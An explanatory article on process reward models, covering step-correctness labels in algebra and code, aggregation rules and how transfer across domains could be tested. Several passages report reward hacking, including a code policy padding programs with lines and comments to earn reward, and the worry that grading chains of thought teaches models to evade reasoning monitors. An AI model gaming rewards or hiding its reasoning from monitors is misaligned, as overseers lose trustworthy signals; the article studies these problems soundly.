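# Does process supervision transfer across domains? Step correctness in algebra, code and formal proof

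## What is process supervision, and how would transfer show?

Process supervision trains a model to check reasoning step by step. Annotators label every step in worked solutions, and a reward model (a model that scores another model's output) learns to reproduce those labels. Outcome supervision, the cheaper alternative, gives the whole solution a single label, usually by comparing its final answer with a known one. Most existing step labels are for school and competition mathematics. Transfer means a gain in one domain from step labels collected in another, as when a model trained on labeled algebra is also useful on programs, legal arguments or formal proofs.

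The first systematic comparison of the two methods came from DeepMind. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with human step labels on 1,560 solutions. The methods did about equally well on final answers. When reward models chose among the same model's solutions, the outcome-trained one left 14.8% of answers wrong and the step-trained one left 14.1%. Six months later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI ran the comparison on MATH, a set of much harder competition problems, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The step-trained model did clearly better, choosing correct solutions to 78.2% of the test problems. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference between the two papers' results to scale, since in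 their own data a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. They said it was unknown whether their results would hold outside mathematics.

### Steps, prefixes and two kinds of reward model

In one problem from Lightman and colleagues' labelling interface, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator. The following solution contains a mistake.

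1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 7.
6. So x = 7.

Each line is a step, a unit that receives its own verdict. The prefix at step 3 is the problem plus lines 1 to 3. The first error is in line 5, where the 2 should also have multiplied the 7. The right answer is 14. Line 6 follows correctly from line 5 but is useless because it builds on that error.

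An outcome reward model (ORM) takes a problem and a whole solution and returns one number. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), that number is p = ORM(q, x), the estimated probability that solution x to problem q ends in the right answer. A script can produce the training labels with little effort by comparing final answers, such as 7 and 14, but the label doesn't locate the error in line 5. The script also marks some flawed solutions as correct. Uesato and colleagues reproduce one that claims "there are 2 days in a day" and still reaches the correct total of 12 face masks.

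A process reward model (PRM) returns a number for each step, given the problem and the steps before it:

$$p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}],\, x_t)$$

To build one, developers take a language model and fine-tune it so that after the last token of each step it outputs the probability that the step is correct. If $y_t$ is 1 for a step labelled correct and 0 for a step labelled wrong, training minimises the binary cross-entropy over the T labelled steps:

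$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\,\big]$$

A score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to this loss if the step is correct and about 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes add the most. Lightman and colleagues maximise the log-likelihood of the label, which is equivalent to minimising this loss, except that their annotators used three labels (positive, neutral and negative).

Both groups follow a first-error rule, under which only the position of the first wrong step matters. In the example, the labels run 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. Lightman and colleagues stop there and drop line 6, while Uesato and colleagues label everything after the first major mistake as incorrect. Stopping early reduces the labelling work and makes the comparison with outcome labels fairer, because the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Humans labelled the steps in both projects. Later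 datasets often use Monte Carlo labels instead, which define a step's correctness by how many sampled continuations from that step end in the right answer.

### From step scores to a choice

The most common use of a PRM is to rank finished solutions. In best-of-N, a generator model writes N solutions to the same problem, the PRM scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. This requires combining the step scores into a single score per solution. The usual method is minimum aggregation, which takes the lowest step score, on the grounds that one wrong step is enough to make a solution wrong. The main alternative is to multiply the step scores together. Lightman and colleagues tried both on 1,860 solutions per problem and found little difference (78.2% of problems solved with the product, 77.6% with the minimum). However, the product penalises longer solutions. Ten steps at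 0.95 each have a minimum of 0.95 but a product of about 0.60, which could matter when a PRM moves to a domain where solutions have more steps.

Majority voting samples several solutions and takes the most common answer, without using a reward model. Weighted majority voting adds up the reward-model scores of the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Suppose five solutions to one problem have the following results.

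| Solution | Final answer | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.2 |
| B | 12 | 0.3 |
| C | 12 | 0.2 |
| D | 15 | 0.9 |
| E | 15 | 0.8 |

Majority voting returns 12, by three votes to two. Weighted voting returns 15, because the scores for 15 sum to 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and the scores for 12 sum to 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. Best-of-N picks solution D and also returns 15. Using the PRM therefore improves on majority voting if 15 is correct and does worse if 12 is correct. The two score-based rules can also disagree. If A, B and C had each scored 0.6, weighted voting would have returned 12 (1.8 against 1.7), while best-of-N would still have returned 15.

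The choice of rule greatly affects how well a PRM appears to transfer. If a PRM has learned nothing relevant to a new domain and gives every solution the same score, weighted voting reduces to majority voting, which is often quite good, while best-of-N reduces to picking a solution at random. Voting also needs answers that match exactly, as Uesato and colleagues point out. This works for integers, but two correct programs rarely match character for character, and a proof has no final answer to vote on.

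A PRM can also guide search, because it can score an unfinished solution. In one of Uesato and colleagues' set-ups, the generator proposes 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM picks the best, and the process repeats until an answer appears or the solution reaches 15 steps. They found that choosing step by step at test time produced 1 to 2 percentage points more wrong answers than scoring complete solutions.

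The remaining use of a PRM is as a reward in training. Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on solutions produced by step-by-step selection, then repeated the cycle. The resulting model got 12.9% of final answers wrong, compared with 12.7% for one trained the same way with an ORM. Other systems use the PRM's scores directly in reinforcement learning, which shifts the model being trained (the policy) towards whatever scores well.

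### What would count as evidence

Each use of a PRM gives a way to test transfer. If step labels from algebra carry over to law, a PRM trained on them should rank legal answers better, find the first error in a legal argument more often, or provide a reward that trains a model to reason better about law.

Ranking is the easiest of these to measure and the least direct. It depends on the generator as much as on the PRM, since no ranking can help on a problem where all N solutions are wrong, or all right. Locating the first error tests the step verdicts directly, but an expert in the new domain has to mark where the errors are. Transfer on this test is uncertain even within mathematics. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) relays a finding that existing PRMs typically fail to generalise to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than ordinary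 language models prompted to criticise each step. Training is the harshest test, because a policy under training keeps shifting towards solutions that the PRM overrates, whereas ranking only exposes the PRM to solutions that the generator happened to write. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can exploit systematic flaws in the scores without reasoning any better.

A raw gain on any of these tests is weak evidence of transfer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a PRM trained on algebra chooses among sixteen answers to each of a set of multiple-choice legal questions and gets 68% right, compared with 60% for a single answer. Majority voting over the same sixteen answers gets 66%, so most of the gain came from sampling more. The PRM's backbone (the language model it was built from) gets 67% when prompted to judge the answers, with no step training. An ORM trained on the same algebra solutions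 also gets 68%, so step labels aren't needed to explain any of the gain.

Majority voting, which needs no reward model, can be more accurate than choosing answers with one. When Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models on recent exam questions, the outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) chose the right answer to 68.9% of the chemistry problems, while majority voting got 71.7% right.

The backbone is harder to control for, because it may have learned to grade solutions before it saw any step labels. Lightman and colleagues first trained their large models on roughly 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, including about 500 million tokens of "critiques grading data". If a PRM built on such a model does well in physics, either the step labels or the backbone could be responsible, and only a run without the step labels can separate the two. This control matters more now because backbones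 have become far stronger since 2023. *BioPRM* (2026), which trains a step checker for biological laboratory protocols, cites the known weaknesses of learned step verifiers as a reason to compare them with prompted critics.

Isolating the effect of step labels requires comparing a PRM with an ORM trained on the same solutions. The large-scale comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* did not do this, because its ORM was trained on a much larger set of solutions that did not overlap with the PRM's. Lightman and colleagues recognized the problem and ran a smaller experiment in which the reward models were trained on identical solutions and differed only in their labels, which came from the large PRM instead of human annotators. The models trained on step labels performed better at every dataset size. This is the cleanest evidence for process supervision in either founding paper, though it covers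 only MATH.

The control matters all the more because outcome training can teach a model to check steps. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They guessed that recognising a sound step is simpler for the model than working out the final answer internally. They also cautioned that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the effect deliberately, rewarding a verifier only for predicting outcomes correctly, and reports better step checking. So a maths-trained PRM that succeeds on code does not by itself show that step labels transfer.

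The last control is a PRM trained in the target domain, which shows roughly how much step supervision could help there. If a PRM trained on legal reasoning reached 69% in the invented example, the algebra PRM's 68% would be close to the best that step supervision could do. If it reached 80%, the algebra labels would be a poor substitute for legal ones. If it did no better than majority voting, the problem would be with the test or with process supervision in law generally, and the algebra PRM's failure would not be evidence about transfer.

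### Where the method stands in 2026

PRMs have become less common as a reward in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a reward made of simple rules: a check of the final answer in mathematics, a compiler and test cases for code, and a reward for correct formatting, weighted equally with accuracy. Training with this reward alone raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, both outcome-based and process-based, partly because of reward hacking, in which the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model also takes extra computing and makes training more complex.

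DeepSeek also tried PRMs early on and dropped them. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company had trouble defining a single small step in general reasoning and telling whether an intermediate step was correct. These two problems bear on transfer much more directly than reward hacking, which is a drawback of using PRMs as training rewards in any domain, including algebra, but does not affect their use for ranking. Without clear boundaries between steps, a PRM trained on algebra has no obvious units to score. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with agents, which are models that act through software tools. The correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, so developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome.

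Rule-based rewards like DeepSeek's are now standard. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the newest type of post-training. This method works where a program can check the result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that reliable rewards are much harder to get in open-ended work. A PRM that transferred would be most useful there.

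OpenAI has a different objection, based on safety. On 29 September 2026 the company published guidelines for reinforcement learning which, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, known as the chain of thought. The purpose is to keep models from learning to evade the monitors that read it. Training has not always followed this practice. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that graders had access to the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic has had similar accidents.

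This is close to a reversal of the 2023 position. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision has a safety advantage because it directly rewards chains of thought that humans endorse. The worry now is that a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write whatever reasoning the grader scores highly, and monitoring that reasoning would then lose its value. The restriction applies only to what enters the reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitors that check a model's reasoning, as well as its actions, for mistakes and unsafe behaviour. A PRM could do this monitoring, or rank finished solutions, without its scores being used to train the model.

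## What makes a step of algebra correct?

A transfer test compares a reward model's scores with a definition of a correct step, and mathematics alone has several such definitions, three of which underlie most datasets. A step has *validity* if it is true and follows from what came before. Its *success chance* is the probability that a given model, continuing from that step, reaches the right final answer. Its *progress* is how much it changes the success chance. Models trained on any of the three are called PRMs, even though the labels can differ for the same line of school algebra.

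Take the question "What is the largest solution of x² = 4x?" and this answer to it.

1. We need the largest x for which x² = 4x.
2. Divide both sides by x, which leaves x = 4.
3. The largest solution is 4.

The final answer is right, but line 2 is invalid. The equation has two solutions, 0 and 4, and line 2 loses the 0 because dividing by x is valid only when x isn't zero. If the question had been about the smallest solution, the same line would have led to a wrong answer. Replacing line 2 with the factorisation x(x − 4) = 0 would keep both solutions. Line 1 is true but only restates the question.

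### What human annotators count as correct

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first "major mistake" in a solution, defined as a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Line 2 meets the first condition if the annotator reads "x = 4" as a claim about every solution of the equation. It doesn't meet the second, because a solver can go from x = 4 to the right answer without undoing anything. The second condition can catch a step that asserts nothing false, such as "Let's look only at negative x", which the solver has to take back before reaching 4.

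Annotators disagreed even on grade-school problems. The team removed about 20% of its data because the annotator often disagreed with others or because annotators had flagged the problem as ambiguous. In one set of solutions with right answers, the share containing a flawed step was 4.8% if both raters had to call the step flawed and 18.0% if one rater was enough.

The labelling instructions for PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset, define three labels. A neutral step is reasonable, correct and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also moves the solution forward. Every other step is negative. Line 1 is therefore neutral, line 2 is negative, and the factorisation is positive. Taken literally, the instructions also make a true step negative if its arithmetic is too long to check easily, so the label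 depends on more than validity. The main text of the paper describes neutral differently, as a label for ambiguous cases such as "a poor suggestion that is technically still valid".

Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral steps as correct when scoring solutions, so progress had little effect on the score. They had wanted to record progress because of a problem in their early data collection. Labellers chose among several candidate steps, and the solution continued from a positive step or, if there was none, from a neutral one. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but barely approached an answer.

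PRM800K probably contains few cases like line 2, where an invalid step leads to a right answer. For most of the dataset, the team picked solutions that had wrong final answers but that its current PRM rated highly, because the PRM must have been mistaken about at least one step in each.

The most widely used test of step verdicts is ProcessBench, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ProcessBench*. It has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise marked the earliest error in each solution or declared it free of errors. The guidelines describe four kinds of error:

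- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or algebraic manipulation
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption
- conceptual errors, such as a misapplied concept
- completeness errors, such as a missing condition or justification, if the gap affects the solution's validity

Line 2 assumes without justification that x isn't zero, so most annotators would presumably mark it. But someone could object that the gap does no harm here, because the lost solution, 0, is smaller than 4 and can't be the largest. The guidelines don't settle this and leave annotators to rely on their own expertise.

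The condition on completeness errors matters in practice. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier for written proofs using labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, whether or not the gap affects validity. The paper suggests that this labelling rule explains most of the verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench. At three training checkpoints, the verifier flagged an error too early in 158, 236 and 379 solutions. This is consistent with the explanation, but only the last two checkpoints share training data, and the paper acknowledges that the explanation hasn't been tested directly.

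### Success chance as the label

Human labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic method. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, a model called the completer writes N continuations from the step, and a script compares their final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the reference answer $a^*$. This gives a Monte Carlo label, which comes in a soft and a hard version:

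$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*] \qquad\qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A step's soft label is the share of its continuations that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one of them does. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and trained on the hard labels, mainly because they fit a standard language-model training pipeline.

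Suppose, with invented numbers, that the completer answers the x² = 4x question correctly in 6 of 8 attempts, whether it starts from the question alone or from the restatement in line 1. After the division by x, it succeeds in all 8 attempts because only one candidate answer is left. After the factorisation, it succeeds in 7 and picks the wrong root once. The soft labels are then 0.75 for the restatement, 1 for the invalid division and 0.875 for the valid factorisation, and the hard label is 1 for all three.

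Monte Carlo labels can also mark a sound step as wrong. On a hard problem, the completer may fail all eight times after a sound step, which then gets a 0. The label therefore depends on the completer's ability as well as on the step. Wang and colleagues accept that their definition introduces some noise, but find that the labels can still train a useful PRM. When DeepSeek-67B generated 256 solutions for each of 500 MATH problems, choosing among them with the PRM solved 47.0% of the problems, compared with 45.4% for majority voting and 45.3% for an ORM.

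### Progress as the label

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that validity is the wrong target for a reward. A model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer, and what matters in the end is whether it finds one. They also object to raw success chance, because it gives a step credit for the quality of the prefix it started from. Their alternative is the change:

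$$A(s_h, a_h) = Q(s_h, a_h) - Q(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

Here $a_h$ is step h, $s_h$ is everything before it, and Q is the chance of success after that step. In reinforcement learning, A is called the advantage. In one of the paper's examples, a search can keep only two partial solutions. If it ranks them by success chance alone, it places a step that lowers a strong prefix's chance by 0.05 above a step that raises a weak prefix's chance by 0.20. Ranking by progress reverses the order.

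With the invented numbers above, the valid step of restating the equation scores 0, factoring scores +0.125, and the invalid step of dividing by x scores +0.25.

The chance of success from a given step depends on which model continues the solution. Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate model, the prover, instead of the policy they are training. Using the policy's own progress would give the same training update as rewarding final answers alone. A very strong or very weak prover is no use either, because it would succeed or fail from almost any prefix and so assign nearly every step a progress of zero.

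One way to build a prover in between is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. A success chance of p becomes 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a step that raises p from 0.1 to 0.3, progress is 0.20 with one attempt, 0.42 with four and only 0.03 with 32. The step and the policy are the same in each case, so a progress label depends on the prover as well as the mathematics.

Setlur and colleagues report that search guided by both progress and the chance of success was over 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an outcome reward model (ORM). That comparison changes the selection method as well as the label, so it doesn't isolate the effect of measuring progress.

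The table applies each standard to the running example, using the invented completion counts and a strict reading of the human guidelines.

| Standard | Restating the equation | Dividing by x | Factoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major-mistake rule | correct | mistake | correct |
| PRM800K label | neutral | negative | positive |
| ProcessBench | correct | first error | correct |
| Hard Monte Carlo label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
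| Soft Monte Carlo label | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Progress | 0 | +0.25 | +0.125 |

### Why labels stop at the first error

Line 3 of the example, "The largest solution is 4", is true and follows from line 2. But line 2 is invalid, so the argument doesn't establish line 3. Whether line 3 is a correct step depends on whether a step must be true, follow from the previous line, or rest on an argument that is sound from the start.

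Zheng and colleagues describe the more common case, where a solution computes x = 2 when x should be 3. The later steps may follow every rule of algebra but use the wrong number, so it is hard to say whether each is correct. They use the first-error rule because of this ambiguity.

The rule doesn't specify how to label the steps after the first error. Line 3 would be labelled wrong under Uesato and colleagues' scheme, left unlabelled in most of PRM800K, and given a hard Monte Carlo label of 1. A PRM's scores after the first error therefore depend on the labelling convention, and this affects any method that combines the scores of all the steps.

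Some datasets outside pure mathematics drop the rule. In *BioPRM*, unchanged steps after an early error in a laboratory protocol are not automatically wrong, so one protocol can have several labelled errors. In *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers many subjects, the labelling model's prompt says that a good step may correct an earlier mistake. It also tells the model to rate a restatement as only "OK", much like PRM800K's neutral label.

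### How often the standards disagree

Experts applying a single standard disagree a good deal. In ProcessBench, three annotators checked each solution, and the team added a fourth and fifth if needed until three gave the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. About 30% of solutions were lost in this way, although the annotators had reference solutions to help them. (PRM800K's labellers saw only the final answer, because the team didn't want to bias them towards one method.)

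Agreement was lower on harder problems. Among the solutions that were kept, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the error-free ones from GSM8K, but on only 47.8% of the flawed ones from Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. These figures understate the disagreement because they exclude the discarded solutions. The benchmark's labels are therefore more reliable than one expert's would be, but its solutions over-represent errors that people easily agree on.

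Right answers to hard problems often come from flawed reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found a flawed step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. In these solutions, a step's validity is most likely to conflict with its chance of leading to the right answer, as happens when a solver divides x² = 4x by x.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of label matters in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained PRMs on the same 7-billion-parameter backbone with Monte Carlo labels, judge labels (which a language model writes after checking each step) or the human labels of PRM800K. They tested each PRM on best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven benchmarks, and on ProcessBench. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions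 and accuracy on error-free ones.

| Labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The last three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The differences are small in best-of-8 accuracy, where all four PRMs did worse than majority voting (66.2%), but large on ProcessBench. Human labels gave the best ProcessBench score with the fewest solutions, although they cover only MATH problems and about 59% of ProcessBench comes from harder sets. Judge and Monte Carlo labels give the fairest comparison because both used the same 860,000 solutions. Monte Carlo labels did better on GSM8K (74.0 against 60.9) but much worse on Omni-MATH (19.8 against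 36.1).

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak ProcessBench results to noise and to a mismatch between the labels and the goal. They argue that a PRM should judge the current step, whereas Monte Carlo labels train a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome. The mismatch seems at least as important as the noise, because ProcessBench tests whether steps are valid, and a PRM that had learned to predict the chance of success perfectly would still make mistakes on it.

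The clearest evidence comes from solutions that reach the right answer despite a flawed step. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels located the error in 9.6% of such solutions from MATH and 1.2% of those from Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on human labels located it in 50.0% and 28.2%. Since a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels often misses such flaws even in mathematics, its failure to find one in a legal argument with a sound conclusion may be weak evidence about transfer from mathematics to law.

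The label also affects how best to combine step scores. Taking the minimum or the product of the scores worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. Using only the last step's score worked better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, because each score predicts the final outcome and the last one takes the whole solution into account. A transfer experiment that uses the minimum for every PRM therefore puts those trained on Monte Carlo labels at a disadvantage.

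Zhang and colleagues also found that the Monte Carlo and judge labels agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on that subset did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge labels. The team used the same filter to build its released 7-billion-parameter PRM, which reached an F1 of 73.5.

### New definitions in 2026

Several recent papers redefine the label instead of collecting more labels of the old kind. Hard Monte Carlo labels mark many wrong steps as correct because some continuations from them succeed. To address this, *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the chance of success after a step by the chance before it, and labels the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. Requiring the step to raise the chance of success worked less well.

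In the running example, the ratios are 1 for restating, 1.33 for dividing and 1.17 for factoring, so all three steps pass. The rule counts the restatement as correct, whereas a reward equal to the change in the chance of success would give it 0. Neither the rule nor the reward would catch the error in the division step. Zhao and colleagues add a judge and discard any solution where the judge's labels differ from the rule's, which removes about 51% of solutions.

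Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid sampling continuations for most steps. Their label measures how far a step shifts a model's probabilities towards the right answer A and away from M wrong answers $\tilde{A}_m$:

$$r = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}$$

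Here q is the question and s is the step. A restatement barely changes the probabilities, so it scores near zero. Dividing x² = 4x by x makes the answer 4 more likely and the answer 0 less likely, so this step would probably score well.

The method cut labelling time by 84% compared with Monte Carlo labelling. The PRM it produced scored 58.8 on PRMBench, against 49.6 with progress labels and 38.8 with Monte Carlo labels. PRMBench has a broader standard than ProcessBench. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), it sorts errors under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity, so the scores don't measure validity alone. Most invalid steps presumably lead away from the right answer, which would explain how a label that doesn't check validity can still help a PRM find errors.

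Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, keep validity and the first-error rule but use neither human labels nor reference answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that a language model gives to each sign. The score for a first error at step j is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

Suppose the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9 after the three lines of the example. The probability that the first error is at line 2 is then 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, and the probability of no error is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.51. The division passes because the model rates it as plausible. To get more reliable scores, Gadetsky and colleagues rate many solutions together and train the PRM on the joint result. Their PRM was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at locating first errors than the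 same language model rating solutions one at a time.

Explicit step labels still seem to matter for finding errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats a prefix as valid while its score is at least 0.5, and places the first error where the score falls below that. Its method beat a PRM trained on step labels in the same set-up by 9.2%, but the best overall ProcessBench result in that comparison came from Zhang and colleagues' released PRM, which had much more step-level supervision.

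## What makes a step of a program correct?

The line `total = 0` in a program is an instruction to store a value, so it can't be true or false the way the claim "x = 4" can in an algebra solution. Its correctness depends on the program's specification (what the program is supposed to do) and on the lines around it.

The Python code below should return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Suppose the programmer's plan was "Add up 1 to n in a loop, then return the total".

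```python
total = 0
for i in range(n):
    total += i
return total + n
```

`range(n)` counts from 0 to n − 1, so the loop never adds n, but the last line does. The loop seems to contain an off-by-one error if you read it without that line. For n = 3, the loop leaves 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 in `total`, and the program correctly returns 3 + 3 = 6. The result is also correct for larger n, because n(n − 1)/2 + n = n(n + 1)/2.

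A reviewer who compares the code with the plan will find two mistakes: the loop stops too early, and the last line adds something that the plan doesn't mention. Running the code reveals no error, because the last line makes up for the early stop. In algebra, a solver who wrongly derives x = 7 can't make it true by adding more lines. The first-error rule and minimum aggregation come from mathematics and therefore fit code badly. The first-error rule works only if a wrong step stays wrong, and minimum aggregation works only if one bad step ruins the solution.

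### Preconditions and postconditions

The closest thing to a local standard for code is a precondition, which must be true before a piece of code runs, paired with a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. The piece is correct if, whenever it starts with the precondition true, it ends with the postcondition true. For the whole program above, the precondition is that n is a non-negative whole number, and the postcondition is that the returned value equals 1 + … + n. The limit on n is needed because the program returns −2 for n = −2, where there is nothing to add up and the natural answer is 0.

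Inside the program, the verdicts depend on which condition someone writes between the loop and the return line.

| Condition after the loop | Loop | Return line |
|---|---|---|
| `total` equals 1 + … + n (the plan) | wrong | wrong |
| `total` equals 1 + … + (n − 1) | correct | correct |

Under the plan's condition, the return line is also wrong, because it would return a value that is too large by n. The code is the same in both rows, but under the other condition both pieces are correct and fit together.

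Validity has a counterpart in code only once someone has written the conditions for each line. The training problems in the work described below come with a description of the whole program and unit tests, but no conditions for each line. Unit tests run a finished program on chosen inputs and check its outputs. Most step labels for code therefore come from test results on a finished program, and the methods differ mainly in which finished program they test.

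### Can the program still be completed?

The Monte Carlo label from mathematics calls a prefix correct if it can still lead to a right result. In code, this label separates good prefixes from bad ones only if it takes into account how likely a given model is to reach that result, because nearly every prefix can still be completed correctly. After the loop above, a model could write `return total + n`, or ignore `total` and write `return n * (n + 1) // 2`. Even a first line of `total = 999` does no harm if the next line is `total = 0`. The main exceptions are prefixes that have already returned a wrong answer, crashed or entered an endless loop.

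*Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) labels program prefixes, taken line by line, by sampling. The model being trained wrote up to 20 completions of each prefix, and the prefix counted as correct if any of them passed all the unit tests. If each completion succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a "correct" label is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. That is 18% for p = 0.01, 64% for p = 0.05 and 99% for p = 0.2, so a prefix that the model completes successfully only one time in twenty will usually be labelled correct. Allowing more attempts would make the label more lenient.

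Testing every prefix takes a lot of compute, so Dai and colleagues used a binary search. In their five-line example, the search first tries the three-line prefix, which the model can complete, and then the four-line prefix, which it can't. Lines 4 and 5 get the label "incorrect" after two checks instead of five. The search relies on the principle that adding lines can't make an uncompletable prefix completable. But the test only samples completions, so a prefix can fail it while a longer one passes. For example, a model might write `return total` after the off-by-one loop 20 times in a row, even though the program's actual next line corrects the error.

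The resulting PRM supplied rewards for reinforcement learning, alongside a reward for passing the tests. It also initialised the value function, which predicts future reward. LiveCodeBench is a regularly updated set of problems from programming contests. Qwen2.5-7B solved 27.5% of them at the first attempt when trained without a PRM, and 30.1% after the same training with the PRM used in both ways. For Doubao-Lite, an in-house model at ByteDance, the figures were 28.2% and 29.8%.

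These gains depended heavily on which labelled programs were used to train the PRM. With a PRM trained on all of them, Doubao-Lite reached only 26.9%, which is worse than with no PRM. The 29.8% came from training the PRM only on programs that failed their tests but had a prefix the model could complete. This filter removes every program that passes on the first attempt, including the summation program above, so the training data contains many examples of odd-looking code that fails and few of odd-looking code that works.

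The policy also found two ways to exploit the PRM. It could collect more reward by writing more lines, so Dai and colleagues divided the line rewards by the length of the program. It could also fill the program with comments, which are easier to write than correct code. A comment can't break the program, so the completion rule gives it the same good label as the code before it. To prevent this, the team gave comments a neutral label of 0. Lightman and colleagues could count PRM800K's neutral steps as correct when ranking finished solutions, but doing so in training, where each line can earn a reward, would reward the policy for padding.

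### Altering a program that works

An earlier approach avoids sampled completions by starting from a program known to be correct. In *Let's reward step by step*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2023) took the reference solutions in MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems, and labelled every line positive. To get other labels, they converted each solution into a syntax tree, a structured form in which software can swap one operator for another. They changed one operation at a time and ran the tests, labelling the altered line negative if the program failed and neutral if it still passed.

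Suppose the reference solution to the summation problem loops over `range(1, n + 1)` and ends with `return total`. Changing `total += i` to `total -= i` makes the program return −6 for n = 3, so the altered line is labelled negative. But the same line would have been fine if the program had ended with `return -total`. The label marks the line as inconsistent with the rest of the reference solution, which the PRM isn't given when it scores the line. The PRM can instead learn which lines usually go wrong, given how people usually continue. This is useful because most people who subtract in a summing loop have made a mistake, but the resulting score reflects how people usually write code as much as whether the line is correct.

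Ma and colleagues used the PRM to guide a line-by-line search on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems. The share solved rose from 36.6% to 41.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model (about eight more problems) and from 41.5% to 44.5% for a 13-billion-parameter one (about five more). The gains shrink to 3.1 and 1.2 percentage points when measured against the scores the models' developers had published for greedy decoding (always taking the most likely next token). Ma and colleagues didn't compare the PRM with an ORM, so their results don't show whether labelling individual lines was necessary.

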